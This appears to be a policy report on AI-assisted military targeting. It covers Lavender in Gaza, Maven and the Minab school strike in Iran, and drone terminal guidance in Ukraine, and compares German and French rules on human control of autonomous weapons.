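Later reporting supports parts of the officers' account. In December 2024 the Washington Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction before the war, and cut this to one when the war began. The same month, the New York Times described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had kept to the law. The higher tolerance for civilian deaths is fairly well established, but the 37,000 names, the 10 per cent and the 20 seconds still come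 only from the original interviews. The Guardian published these figures too, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation.

### Maven in American use

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Palantir has since turned it into the Maven Smart System, which covers most of the kill chain. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a March 2026 presentation of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven merges radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike, and proposes a munition and a direction of attack. It replaced eight or nine separate systems. Stanley was speaking at a Palantir conference, so his account is better evidence of the system's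 purpose than of how well it works.

The often-quoted cut from 2,000 targeting staff to 20 comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its methods largely in exercises. The figure measures the labour needed for a given output, not how many of the targets were right. Emelia Probasco's 2024 study of the corps, *Building the Tech Coalition*, also reports a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. With 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

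The public data on accuracy is poor and old. Air Force Times reported that Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures date from early 2024 or before, and the software has changed a great deal since. They also cover only image recognition, which is just one of Maven's functions. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

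### The strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officials confirmed that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, said that AI tools sifted data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster. These statements don't show how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, how many proposals people rejected, or how long people took to decide. In March, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) described the details of Maven's role as unclear, and much about it remains unclear.

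Claude's role is less clear. Claude is a language model from the American company Anthropic, and Maven had included it since late 2024. Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest".

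Both accounts could be true, since other software can turn points of interest into a ranked target list. To judge how far Claude influenced the choice, an investigator would need to know how many of the marked places an analyst dropped before they reached the list. (Anthropic has since lost its Pentagon work in a dispute over the limits it set.)

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian casualties, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

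The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. ProPublica reported that Bellingcat, an open-source research group, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. A preliminary American assessment also found the United States at fault, an official told NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump had blamed Iran without giving evidence. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

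The building was also recognisably a school. It had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which was the apparent target, but satellite images show a wall separating it from the compound by 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school had its own website.

The only accounts of what happened inside the American targeting system come from officials and others who spoke to journalists. According to the Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The imagery they used was seven years old, according to the New York Times.

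Early reports mostly cleared AI of blame. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound was probably a deliberate target from a list Central Command had built over decades. Military lawyers check that list, and reviewers should have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school online.

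EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a more complicated account that Bloomberg published in October, based on people involved in the internal review. The military's records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person made the final decision.

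Bloomberg's account is compatible with human error as the original cause. People left the database out of date, Maven carried the mistake into a list, and other people approved the list. Without Maven, planners might well have chosen the same site from the same database. A slower process would have given them more chances to look at a recent picture, though earlier reviews done without AI had also missed the school.

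Albergotti's point about what AI could have noticed is reasonable about the technology in general, but Maven did not yet have that ability on the morning of the strike. Central Command, the Pentagon and Palantir changed the system afterwards so that it could reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. They made dozens of changes and added more public information about civilian activity. Maven still cannot correct the official database.

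More reviewers would not have helped much if they all consulted the same record. Using a search engine as a second source would have helped more than adding another officer. The Decoder notes that a separate procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target is optional in American doctrine, and that it is unclear whether anyone started it for Minab.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. American forces had acted recklessly in that strike and before another on a sports centre in Lamerd, according to the Reuters report in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence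 showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument holds whether or not Maven recommended the school, because the people who plan and approve an attack have the duty to verify its target.

The Pentagon's investigation of the Iran school strike could settle most of the open points. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By late October the Pentagon had neither published them nor set a date for doing so.

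### Last-seconds guidance in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine rely on first-person-view drones, small and cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. The radio link often fails just before impact, because jammers tend to be near the things they protect and because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British defence institute RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their target, for this and other reasons.

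Terminal guidance, or last-mile targeting, is meant to get the drone through those last seconds. The pilot flies towards a vehicle, often one that a reconnaissance drone has already found, places a marker over it on the screen and locks on. A small computer on the drone stores that patch of the image. In each new video frame, it searches near the last position for the best match, measures how far the match has drifted from the aim point, and steers to correct this. Smoke or a similar vehicle passing close to the target can break the lock.

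The pilot picks the target, but choosing when to lock on is difficult. Suppose the drone flies at 25 metres per second and its camera image is 640 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees.

| Distance at lock-on | Length of a six-metre truck on screen | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 500 metres | 4 pixels | 20 seconds |
| 100 metres | 19 pixels | 4 seconds |
| 50 metres | 38 pixels | 2 seconds |

Locking on early helps the drone get past more jammers, but the pilot then commits it to a target that is only a blur on the screen, unless a reconnaissance crew with a better camera has identified the truck. Locking on early also leaves more time in which someone could walk up to the truck after the pilot can no longer call off the attack.

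The most quoted hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS study of autonomous warfare in Ukraine, which reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent to between 70 and 80. An army needs almost seven drones per hit at a 15 per cent success rate, and fewer than one and a half at 75 per cent. These figures are not from a controlled trial, and crews may use the autonomously guided drones on easier targets. Watling and Reynolds's estimate also implies that 20 to 40 per cent of drones get through, which is a higher starting point than Bondar's. A large improvement is plausible, but fivefold may be an overestimate.

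Such drones were still rare when the best public counts appeared. Bondar put Ukraine's 2024 purchases of AI-enhanced drones at about 10,000, or half a per cent of the nearly two million drones made. In 2025 Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, enough for less than one per cent of the roughly 4.5 million first-person-view drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, though other firms sell guidance modules too. Neither army publishes a total for 2026. Terminal guidance is probably much more common by now, but we can't tell from the older counts whether most drones have it.

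Russia has used similar guidance on its Lancet loitering munition, and published videos show it locking onto targets. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets by itself. If that is right, the V2U meets the usual description of an autonomous weapon. The claim rests on Ukraine's own examination of captured hardware, which can show how capable the drone's computer and software are but not how often crews let it select targets.

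Both armies also get around jamming without AI by flying some drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. The cable keeps the pilot's picture clear and lets the pilot turn the drone away until the moment of impact. It also adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Still, these drones weaken the claim that jamming forces armies to let software control the last seconds of flight.

### Where the last effective judgement fell

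In this comparison, a judgement is effective if someone looked at evidence about the particular target and could have changed the outcome. The entries for Gaza and Minab depend on the press accounts being right.

| | What the software did | Last effective human judgement | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, Lavender | Scored people and marked them as militants | For many names, none; people had set the threshold and the civilian limit | Anonymous officers, partly supported by later reporting; the military denies it |
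| Iran, Minab school | Recommended a site from an outdated database | Years earlier, when someone last classified the site from current evidence | Strong on the strike and the school; anonymous sources on Maven |
| Ukraine, terminal guidance | Steered a drone onto a chosen vehicle | Seconds before impact, when the pilot locked on | Good on how it works; weak on hit rates and numbers |

Officers approved the strikes in all three cases, so a rule requiring a human in the loop would have been met in Gaza and Minab, at least formally. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw in Minab a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is fair in that people can trust a system more than its information deserves, but a drone pilot who locks on to a truck has at least just seen the target.

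The three cases also need different remedies. A way to abort the missile in flight would not have saved the children in Minab, because those who fired it apparently believed the building was military. Someone needed to check the site against a recent source before approving the target. With Lavender, an analyst needed enough time, and permission, to reject a name. A Ukrainian pilot mostly needs a clearer picture and a link that lasts longer. If drones like the V2U begin to choose their own targets, those improvements will not be enough, because the pilot's last judgement will be about a stretch of road over the next half hour rather than a particular truck.

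## What human role does Germany's defence ministry require?

The German defence ministry's rules require people to decide whether a weapon is used, set the limits within which it may attack, and answer for the result. They do not require anyone to approve each attack. The ministry accepts in principle that a weapon's user may assess a stretch of road in advance rather than a particular truck. How much more a person must do depends on the circumstances, and the ministry has published little about who assesses those circumstances or how.

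Germany's defence ministry (BMVg) sets out its rules in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an AI concept numbered K-9000/102. The concept has been in force since 9 April and covers everything from office software to weapons, in both the ministry and the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. In August the ministry published a version based largely on a classified one. The main text of the public version ends on page 36, but the government had told parliament that the concept ran to 46 pages plus annexes. The difference may be due to layout, but the classified text could also contain more about weapons.

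### Control without interaction

Section 2.3 of the concept describes a "human-centred approach" in which people keep control of critical decisions and AI is a supporting tool, "not itself an autonomous decider". The Bundeswehr (2026) similarly tells the public that people continue to make the important decisions and AI systems support them.

Later in the same section, the BMVg writes that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". Interaction here means a person's action during a particular attack, such as approving or aborting it. The ministry expects such interaction "whenever possible" when forces select and engage targets, but adds that not every use of a weapon strictly requires it.

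These passages are compatible only if the decision left to a person can be made in advance. On that reading, a munition that picks one of three launchers is carrying out the commander's decision, not making its own. This is a defensible use of the word "decision", though someone who read only the first passage would probably expect a larger human role.

The ministry does not define "whenever possible", which can also be read strictly or leniently. If it means technically possible, most attacks outside heavy jamming would need human interaction, because an operator with a working radio link can nearly always approve a strike if a delay is acceptable. If it means possible without losing a military advantage, a commander could skip that interaction merely because he or she was in a hurry. The public version does not specify which rank or office decides how much interaction an operation needs.

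The ministry suggests that less human interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians and civilian infrastructure, than in cities. This makes sense because a judgement made in advance stays valid longer where few civilians are likely to appear. But the air and the sea are not always empty, as the Patriot and *Vincennes* shootdowns showed. How well a crew knows the traffic around it may be a better guide to how much interaction is needed than its distance from a city.

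The ministry also wants to review its ethical principles continuously and adjust them if necessary, taking account of "changes in normative preferences" in times of crisis and conflict. This seems more likely to mean loosening the principles than tightening them, because the same passage refers to opponents whose conduct is incompatible with German values. A standard of human control would be of little use if it weakened once a war began.

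### Nine conditions for control

Section 3.3.5 is more specific and lists nine conditions for weapons with autonomous functions. The list is not complete, because the ministry introduces it with "among other things". Germany and France consider "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase from the 2025 Paris Declaration, assured when people meet these conditions, and want all parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to commit to such conditions.

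Suppose a German battalion is about to use a loitering munition that finds air-defence launchers by itself. The people involved must have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it. An operator who knows only the controls might not realise, for example, that the detector was trained on summer images and performs worse in snow. The people involved must also be able to evaluate and monitor the weapon's reliability. For that, they would need its error rates and a way to notice when these get worse, such as footage of earlier strikes.

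Germany's defence ministry requires people to set the rules for using the weapon and to be able to validate them. If a commander forbids attacks within 200 metres of a hospital, for example, someone has to check that the munition obeys. People must also give each mission a precise framework, including its objective, types of target, duration and area. This condition matters most in practice because it limits the search enough for a person to judge it beforehand. However, the ministry sets no maximum duration or area, so two hours over a town can meet the condition as well as ten minutes over an empty field.

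Other conditions apply before the weapon enters service. Testing and certification must show that it is reliable, safe and predictable, and it must be secure against unwanted access, for instance by a hacker who changes its list of targets. The state must also conduct the weapon review required by Article 36.

The remaining two conditions concern responsibility. People must answer for the decision to use the weapon, for the limits they chose and for any violations of humanitarian law. They may use the weapon only within a responsible human chain of command. These conditions respond to Sparrow's worry about responsibility, but they do not remove the difficulty in criminal law that Heyns points out. The BMVg also weakens its own position elsewhere in the concept by requiring a responsible "person or system component" for every decision, since a component cannot answer for anything. This wording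 is probably loose drafting by someone thinking of software logs.

None of the nine conditions requires anyone to watch the target or to be able to call off the attack. The Bundestag research service's November paper on human control includes monitoring and effective means of intervention among its criteria, along with understanding, predictability and the attribution of responsibility. The Franco-German list covers the last three well. It is strong on what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because it requires informed people who accept responsibility, but weaker on what they call tracking, because the munition does not have to respond when the commander's reasons for the attack no longer hold.

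This is defensible for an empty road, but in a town, protection depends on a separate statement, outside the nine conditions, that cities may need more interaction.

The ministry's testing rules fill part of the gap. Staff who did not develop a system must validate it, and revalidate it after any retraining. High-risk systems must also pass "zero-failure tests", sets of cases in which they may make no mistakes. Such tests are useful, but how much they show depends on the number of cases. A detector that makes no mistakes in 300 representative cases could still have a true error rate of just under 1 per cent. At that rate, a munition that scanned 500 vehicles during a flight might misclassify about five of them.

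### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon?

Germany rejects weapons beyond human control, but its definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) covers almost no weapons. The BMVg defines a LAWS in footnote 11 of the concept, agreed with the Foreign Office, as a weapon system meant primarily to use lethal force against persons alone. To meet the definition, the system must also perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all "without any human influence and control".

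A weapon must meet every part of this definition. The table applies the definition to a loitering munition that a soldier launches over an area to attack any armoured vehicle it finds, without further confirmation.

| Part of the definition | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|
| Meant primarily for lethal force against persons alone | No. Its purpose is to destroy vehicles, although it kills their crews |
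| No human influence or control | No. A soldier launched it and chose the area and type of target |
| Perceives its surroundings and internal state | Yes, through its camera and its readings of position and battery |
| Assesses the situation and decides | Arguably, since it classifies vehicles and picks one |
| Acts rationally | Unclear, because the footnote does not explain what this means for software |
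| Evaluates the result and learns from it | No. It blows itself up |

The munition does not meet three parts of the ministry's definition, and missing one would be enough to exclude it. But it does fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Bundestag research service also considers the prevailing one.

Even a drone that hunted individual soldiers in a trench would meet only the first part of the definition, because somebody launched it and it learned nothing from the attack. The V2U, which Ukraine believes can choose its own targets, would fall outside the definition for the same reasons. It is hard to think of a weapon meeting the whole definition that any army would want. A weapon that learned during combat would also break the ministry's own rule that a retrained system must be validated again.

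The definition is less of a problem than this suggests, because Germany also wants to regulate some of the weapons outside it. The federal government's answer to parliament, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. The government wants an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for those with autonomous functions under human control. The anti-vehicle munition would come under these rules, and the nine conditions would apply to it. States may also find it easier to agree on a narrow ban.

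But the definition is so narrow that the promise to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) rules out almost nothing by itself, and it can mislead the public. In the concept, the ministry complains that people wrongly equate the Bundeswehr's use of AI with LAWS, and it wants to correct them. Under the ministry's own definition, that use would hardly ever count as LAWS, even if a drone selected and killed people without anyone confirming the attack.

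### From the 2020 answer to the CORRECTIV statements

In September 2026 Eckert, a reporter for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV, compared the concept with the government's 2020 answer to the Left party's parliamentary group. The government had written that a human must decide, control and be responsible for "the deployment as such with its limits and conditions". In particular, the decision to use lethal force and responsibility for it had to remain with a human.

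The ministry's spokeswoman told CORRECTIV that the decision to use military force "remains with the human". She said the extent to which partly autonomous functions could be used depended on the case. Eckert concludes that the ministry now interprets human control more broadly than before.

The wording has changed less than this implies. A decision on a deployment "with its limits and conditions" could already mean one made in advance, and the German word *Einsatz* can mean a whole mission as well as a single use of a weapon. But the ministry now states openly that some uses need no interaction, and gives examples. Eckert also goes too far when he says the policy lets weapons act alone as long as a human is involved somewhere in the chain, because the nine conditions require more than that. He is right, though, that the ministry has not specified where in the chain that person must be. The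 spokeswoman left the question open when asked which steps of an attack a human must decide.

Her first example was a ship whose defence system, once a person has cleared it to fire, engages incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. The case for allowing this is strong for missiles, as discussed earlier, but attack boats may have a crew. A boat travelling at 40 knots takes about four minutes to cover five kilometres, which gives an officer time to check whether it could be a fishing boat and perhaps fire a warning shot. A captain could reasonably give the system standing permission to fire on missiles but not on boats.

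The other example was "suppressive fire against enemy positions" to rescue isolated soldiers. Suppressive fire is meant to keep enemy soldiers under cover so that they cannot shoot back. Eckert considers this example more contentious, and it is, because the fire is aimed at places where people are.

The ministry's statement could cover a remote gun whether an officer or the gun itself picks the positions to fire at, but the second is more worrying. If an officer marks a trench on a map and the gun fires at it for ten minutes, it does what artillery has long done. If the gun looks for movement and muzzle flashes and chooses where to shoot, it is selecting people as targets, and it may not recognise that one of them has put his hands up.

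The risk to civilians also grows the longer the gun fires. On the village road in the earlier example, there is a 28 per cent chance that at least one civilian arrives during 20 minutes of fire. A commander might accept that risk to save a surrounded patrol, but she could reduce it by having someone watch the camera. With or without that person, the gun would not be a LAWS under footnote 11, because somebody ordered the fire.

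### Enemy autonomy, speed and the cost of refusing AI

One of the ministry's reasons for wanting this freedom is that German troops may face opponents who do not share their scruples. The ministry expects that enemies may increasingly hand decisions and the authority to engage targets to autonomous systems, whose behaviour would be complex, unexpected and sometimes impossible to predict. Niemeyer (2026), in *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet*, reports on a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians near Zaporizhzhia in July after selecting its own course of action.

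Enemy drones that choose their own targets are a good reason to automate the defence against drones, where the target is a machine and seconds count. They are a much weaker reason to let German weapons attack people without confirmation, because they do not make it any harder for a German operator to look at a truck before striking it.

Speed is another reason. The ministry wants AI to shorten the path from sensor to weapon, making combat faster and more precise. It also hopes that many small networked units could overwhelm the enemy's command. If that worked, a German commander approving every strike might become the bottleneck. The pressure for speed would then come from the ministry's own plans as well as from the enemy.

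The ministry also requires staff to weigh the risks of *not* using AI. It says that without AI, the Bundeswehr might be inferior to its enemies and, with fewer people available, lose some abilities altogether. It adds that people are sometimes slower and more error-prone than AI systems. These claims are plausible, and risk assessments often ignore the risks of doing nothing. But the concept gives no figures, and it treats a ban on a risky system as a last resort.

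It is not yet clear how to do the weighing. The German government told parliament in April that the concept would provide guidelines, but the concept sets out a general approach of maximising opportunities and reducing risks, and leaves the details to a further regulation.

### What the critics want

The law professor Marxsen argues that Germany must press hard for international regulation, because states have neither banned fully autonomous weapons nor agreed on a convention on AI in weapons, and the idea of human control remains imprecise. The ministry largely agrees with his assessment. It concedes that there is no common international understanding of how to put human control into practice, and it can point to its joint work with France. But Germany could make its own rules more precise without a treaty, for example by publishing maximum durations for missions in cities or requiring a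 way to abort.

Fersen (2026) goes further in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*. Writing for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a group named after the Social Democratic politician, he criticises Germany for leaving open the option of lethal autonomous weapons systems. He wants humans alone to control the whole military chain of force. Footnote 11 supports the criticism. If he means this literally, his remedy is too broad, because it would also rule out a ship's automatic defence against missiles, and sailors could die as a result.

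Other critics object to military AI more generally. *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026), an article in the monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, complains that armed forces are handing the choice of targets to technology while hardly anyone discusses the ethical and legal questions. The ministry published its concept four months after it took effect, which did not help such a discussion. In MOZ's *KI-Expertin*, the researcher Jutta Weber says ethical warfare with autonomous weapons is barely possible and calls for clear limits. The public concept requires limits for each mission but leaves their size to the mission's planners.

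### Drones on trial, software in the cloud

The Bundeswehr has begun tactical trials of loitering munitions on NATO's north-eastern flank. Helsing, a German company that already supplies the Bundeswehr, offers autonomous drones and aircraft. In its April answer, the German government said that AI-supported loitering munitions contribute to deterrence, which it called essential to Germany's security.

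The Bundestag paper became public on 24 November, shortly after the trials began, and some media presented it as a warning about these drones. Wiegold disagrees. The paper deals with lethal autonomous weapons in general, and in his reading the Bundeswehr's munitions appear comparatively unproblematic under international law. That seems right as long as an operator confirms the target. It would not necessarily hold if a software update let the same drone search and attack by itself, which the nine conditions would not rule out.

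Parliament has learned little about the details. When asked whether the Bundeswehr requires manufacturers such as Helsing and Rheinmetall to disclose their source code, the government replied only that its contracts include provisions for key technologies. It also said that responsibility for a software error that led an autonomous system to attack civilians could only be assessed case by case. That may be legally correct, but it is hard to reconcile with a concept under which responsibility is meant to be clear in advance.

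The ministry plans to fund most AI shared across the services through its Analytics & Simulation programme, which will run on the Bundeswehr's own cloud. It wants to avoid closed, proprietary software as far as possible, so that it can see how the algorithms work and keep control of its data. This is a reason not to buy a finished targeting platform from a foreign company, although German officers on NATO staffs may still use the alliance's version of Maven.

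The nine conditions apply only to weapons with autonomous functions, so a program that ranked targets for a German commander would come under the concept's more general rules. These require users to check whether the output is plausible, and forbid manipulative formats and suggestive wording. The BMVg also wants training to prevent a harmful habit of accepting AI proposals, and requires staff in critical areas to keep practising without AI. These are sensible precautions against automation bias. But the ministry sets no minimum time for a review, and the tests it describes measure how good the model is, not whether the officer checking its output catches mistakes.

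The measures it suggests for the model, such as accuracy and the F1 score, also contain a hidden choice. The F1 score is twice the number of correct hits, divided by that doubled number plus the false alarms and the misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 people under surveillance, the strict threshold scores 0.65 and the loose one 0.53. F1 is a better measure than overall accuracy, because a program that listed nobody would score zero. But it treats a wrongly listed civilian as exactly as bad as a missed fighter. An engineer who picked the threshold with the best F1 score would be applying that equal weighting, whether or not any commander had agreed to it.

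### What do Germans accept?

*Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey of German opinion on the subject. Masuhr and Schaal work at the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg and wrote the paper for GIDS, a defence research institute in the same city. The polling company Civey questioned a weighted online sample of 2,500 adults across Germany between August and December 2025, before the concept came into force. The margin of error was 2.5 percentage points.

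Just over half of respondents thought it important for Germany to have its own military AI systems, and about a quarter wanted to ban AI in weapons altogether. On autonomous weapons "such as drones", 41 per cent were opposed and 27 per cent in favour. When the question was worded to stress that the system would make lethal decisions by itself, roughly 51 per cent were opposed and 17 per cent in favour.

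Seventy-six per cent of respondents agreed that protecting soldiers' lives should take priority over concerns about autonomous systems, and only 4 per cent disagreed. But 87 per cent wanted people to keep control of AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63 per cent held both views. Masuhr and Schaal call this combination a paradox, because robots at the front may need more autonomy to be effective.

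Someone could consistently want a ship's defences to fire on missiles automatically and a person to confirm every strike in a city, which is close to what the ministry proposes. The survey question about soldiers also left out the hardest trade-off, because respondents weighed soldiers' lives against "concerns" rather than against the lives of civilians. Masuhr and Schaal themselves want future surveys to include questions about civilians.

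The ministry cannot claim the 87 per cent as support for its policy, because the survey had no question on whether control can exist without interaction. Many respondents may have imagined a soldier approving each shot. Masuhr and Schaal acknowledge that people understand human control in different ways. They recommend that the Bundeswehr explain publicly how it will apply its formula, including in the borderline cases on which acceptance may depend. It could usefully begin with the suppressive-fire example.

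## How does France separate acceptable from forbidden autonomy?

France renounces weapons that can go beyond the limits a commander has set, but lets its forces develop weapons that pick and attack targets within those limits. Like Germany, it accepts that a person can judge an attack in advance. French doctrine is more specific than German doctrine about who may change a weapon's limits during a mission. But it does not define how wide those limits may be, so it could still permit a drone that chose its own targets across a whole district all afternoon.

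### SALA and SALIA

In April 2019 the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, promised that "Terminator will not parade on 14 July", the day of France's annual military parade. The next year she asked a new advisory committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. The committee's members include retired generals, engineers, doctors and lawyers. Its opinion, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), defines two kinds of weapon.

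A **SALA** (*système d'armes létal autonome*) is fully autonomous. Its programming allows it to change its own operating rules beyond a fixed framework of use, particularly the rules for engaging targets. It can then compute a decision to act without commanders having assessed the situation.

A **SALIA** (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*) is partially autonomous. The command assesses the situation, takes responsibility, and assigns the weapon tasks within a limited space and time. These tasks can include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. The weapon must have technical safeguards or built-in features that guard against failure and misuse, and that prevent the command from giving up its duties to assess the situation and to report.

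Some weapons, such as a naval mine that reacts to a passing warship, are too simple to fall into either category. The committee also left out decision-support systems, on the grounds that they are not lethal in themselves. A program like Lavender would therefore be neither a SALA nor a SALIA.

The committee's main reasons for rejecting SALA concern obedience. Such weapons would break the chain of command and violate the constitutional principle that the state must be free to use its armed forces as it decides. There would also be no guarantee that they would comply with humanitarian law. The committee mentions dignity too, but it means the dignity of French soldiers, whereas Heyns was concerned with the dignity of the people a machine kills.

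The committee sets conditions for SALIA under five headings: command, risk control, legal compliance, knowledge and trust. The most useful conditions cover changes during a mission and are more specific on this than the nine Franco-German conditions. The command must give every mission an objective, limits in space and time, and rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may change the objective or cancel the mission, and it must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. One SALIA may not send another on a mission beyond the original framework without approval. The committee also calls for a way to deactivate the weapon in an emergency, but only "if appropriate".

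### A drone with its own search area

Suppose a commander has good intelligence that air-defence launchers are hidden in a wood. She sends a drone to search four square kilometres for an hour and allows it to attack one launcher without her further approval. It finds three and picks the nearest.

The drone is not a SALA, because it cannot change its area, time limit or type of target, and the commander assessed the situation before launch. It is a SALIA if its safeguards work. For example, the targeting software must not be able to override the area's boundary, and a hacker must not be able to move it. Someone also has to report what the drone struck. That may require a second sensor, since the drone destroys itself and the enemy may be jamming its link.

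Small changes to the drone or its orders would lead to different results.

| Change to the example | Result under the 2021 opinion |
|---|---|
| The drone marks launchers and an operator decides whether to fire | Decision support, which the opinion does not cover |
| The software allows the drone to leave the area for a better target | SALA |
| The drone leaves the area because of a navigation fault | A SALIA whose safeguard has failed |
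| The commander approves a larger area during the flight | SALIA with a new framework |
| The drone sends a second drone beyond that drone's area | Not allowed without approval from the chain of command |
| The drone revises its model of a launcher during the flight | Unclear; the committee wanted the forces to define when such learning is allowed |

The word "limited" is the weak point because it covers both a drone operating over four square kilometres for one hour and one operating over 400 square kilometres for a day. The second drone covers 2,400 times as many square kilometre-hours, in any of which a school bus could appear. The command would have assessed the situation in both cases, but the second assessment might be worthless by the evening. The committee does not specify how old an assessment may be.

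Even the smaller drone would have been a SALA under an earlier French definition. In July 2020 the deputies Fabien Gouttefarde and Claude de Ganay defined SALA as weapons that choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. The committee quoted this definition nine months later but adopted a narrower one, closer to the position France had taken at the United Nations.

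Confusion persists about the difference between acceptable and forbidden autonomy. Pribetich (2026), a Socialist deputy, told the National Assembly in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* that SALIA are acceptable when a human makes the final decision to engage. If he meant a decision at the moment of attack, his rule is stricter than the committee's, which lets the command assign engagement to the weapon. He may instead have meant a decision made before launch, in which case most readers will have misunderstood him.

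### Does any army want a SALA?

The objection to Germany's definition of LAWS also applies here, because France may have given up something it never wanted. The committee itself remarked that the French definitions describe an "extreme degree" of autonomy, with no human control, and weapons that did not yet exist. According to the 2020 Assemblée nationale report by Gouttefarde and de Ganay, the forces had no operational interest in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, although more autonomous weapons would certainly appear. The two deputies also noted that the major military powers prefer narrow definitions, while many campaigners prefer broad ones that would include even the remotely piloted drones France flew in the Sahel.

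Some experts even consider a weapon that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, because somebody must have programmed it to do so. The committee replies that people can write a rule that lets a machine break its other rules. A SALA is therefore possible, and its designers would be responsible for it.

The ministry responded in 2021 by repeating the renunciation. It condemned "any desire to develop, use or export" weapons that can change their rules for lethal force beyond the initial framework, ActuIA reported. The committee gave a better answer, which was that terrorist groups or hostile states might seek such weapons and that French research should continue so that the forces could defend against them. It also conceded that a weapon that exceeded its instructions might occasionally bring an advantage that a French commander would find acceptable.

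For example, the drone might spot a launcher 300 metres outside its area, about to fire at a French aircraft. An army could easily want the drone to act as a SALA for those few seconds. The committee therefore wants the boundary between SALA and SALIA to depend on technical or organisational guarantees as well as on users' good conduct. This would give the ban a practical effect, since it would forbid software that let the drone leave its area by itself. But it does not restrict what the drone may attack inside the area.

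Pribetich doubts that the guarantees would hold in a war. He calls the criterion too formal and easy to circumvent, because states could build weapons just below the limit and increase their autonomy when needed. He compares this, with reservations, to states that stop just short of building a nuclear weapon. The comparison may understate the problem, because building a bomb takes facilities and material that inspectors can look for, while removing a drone's boundary might take only a software update.

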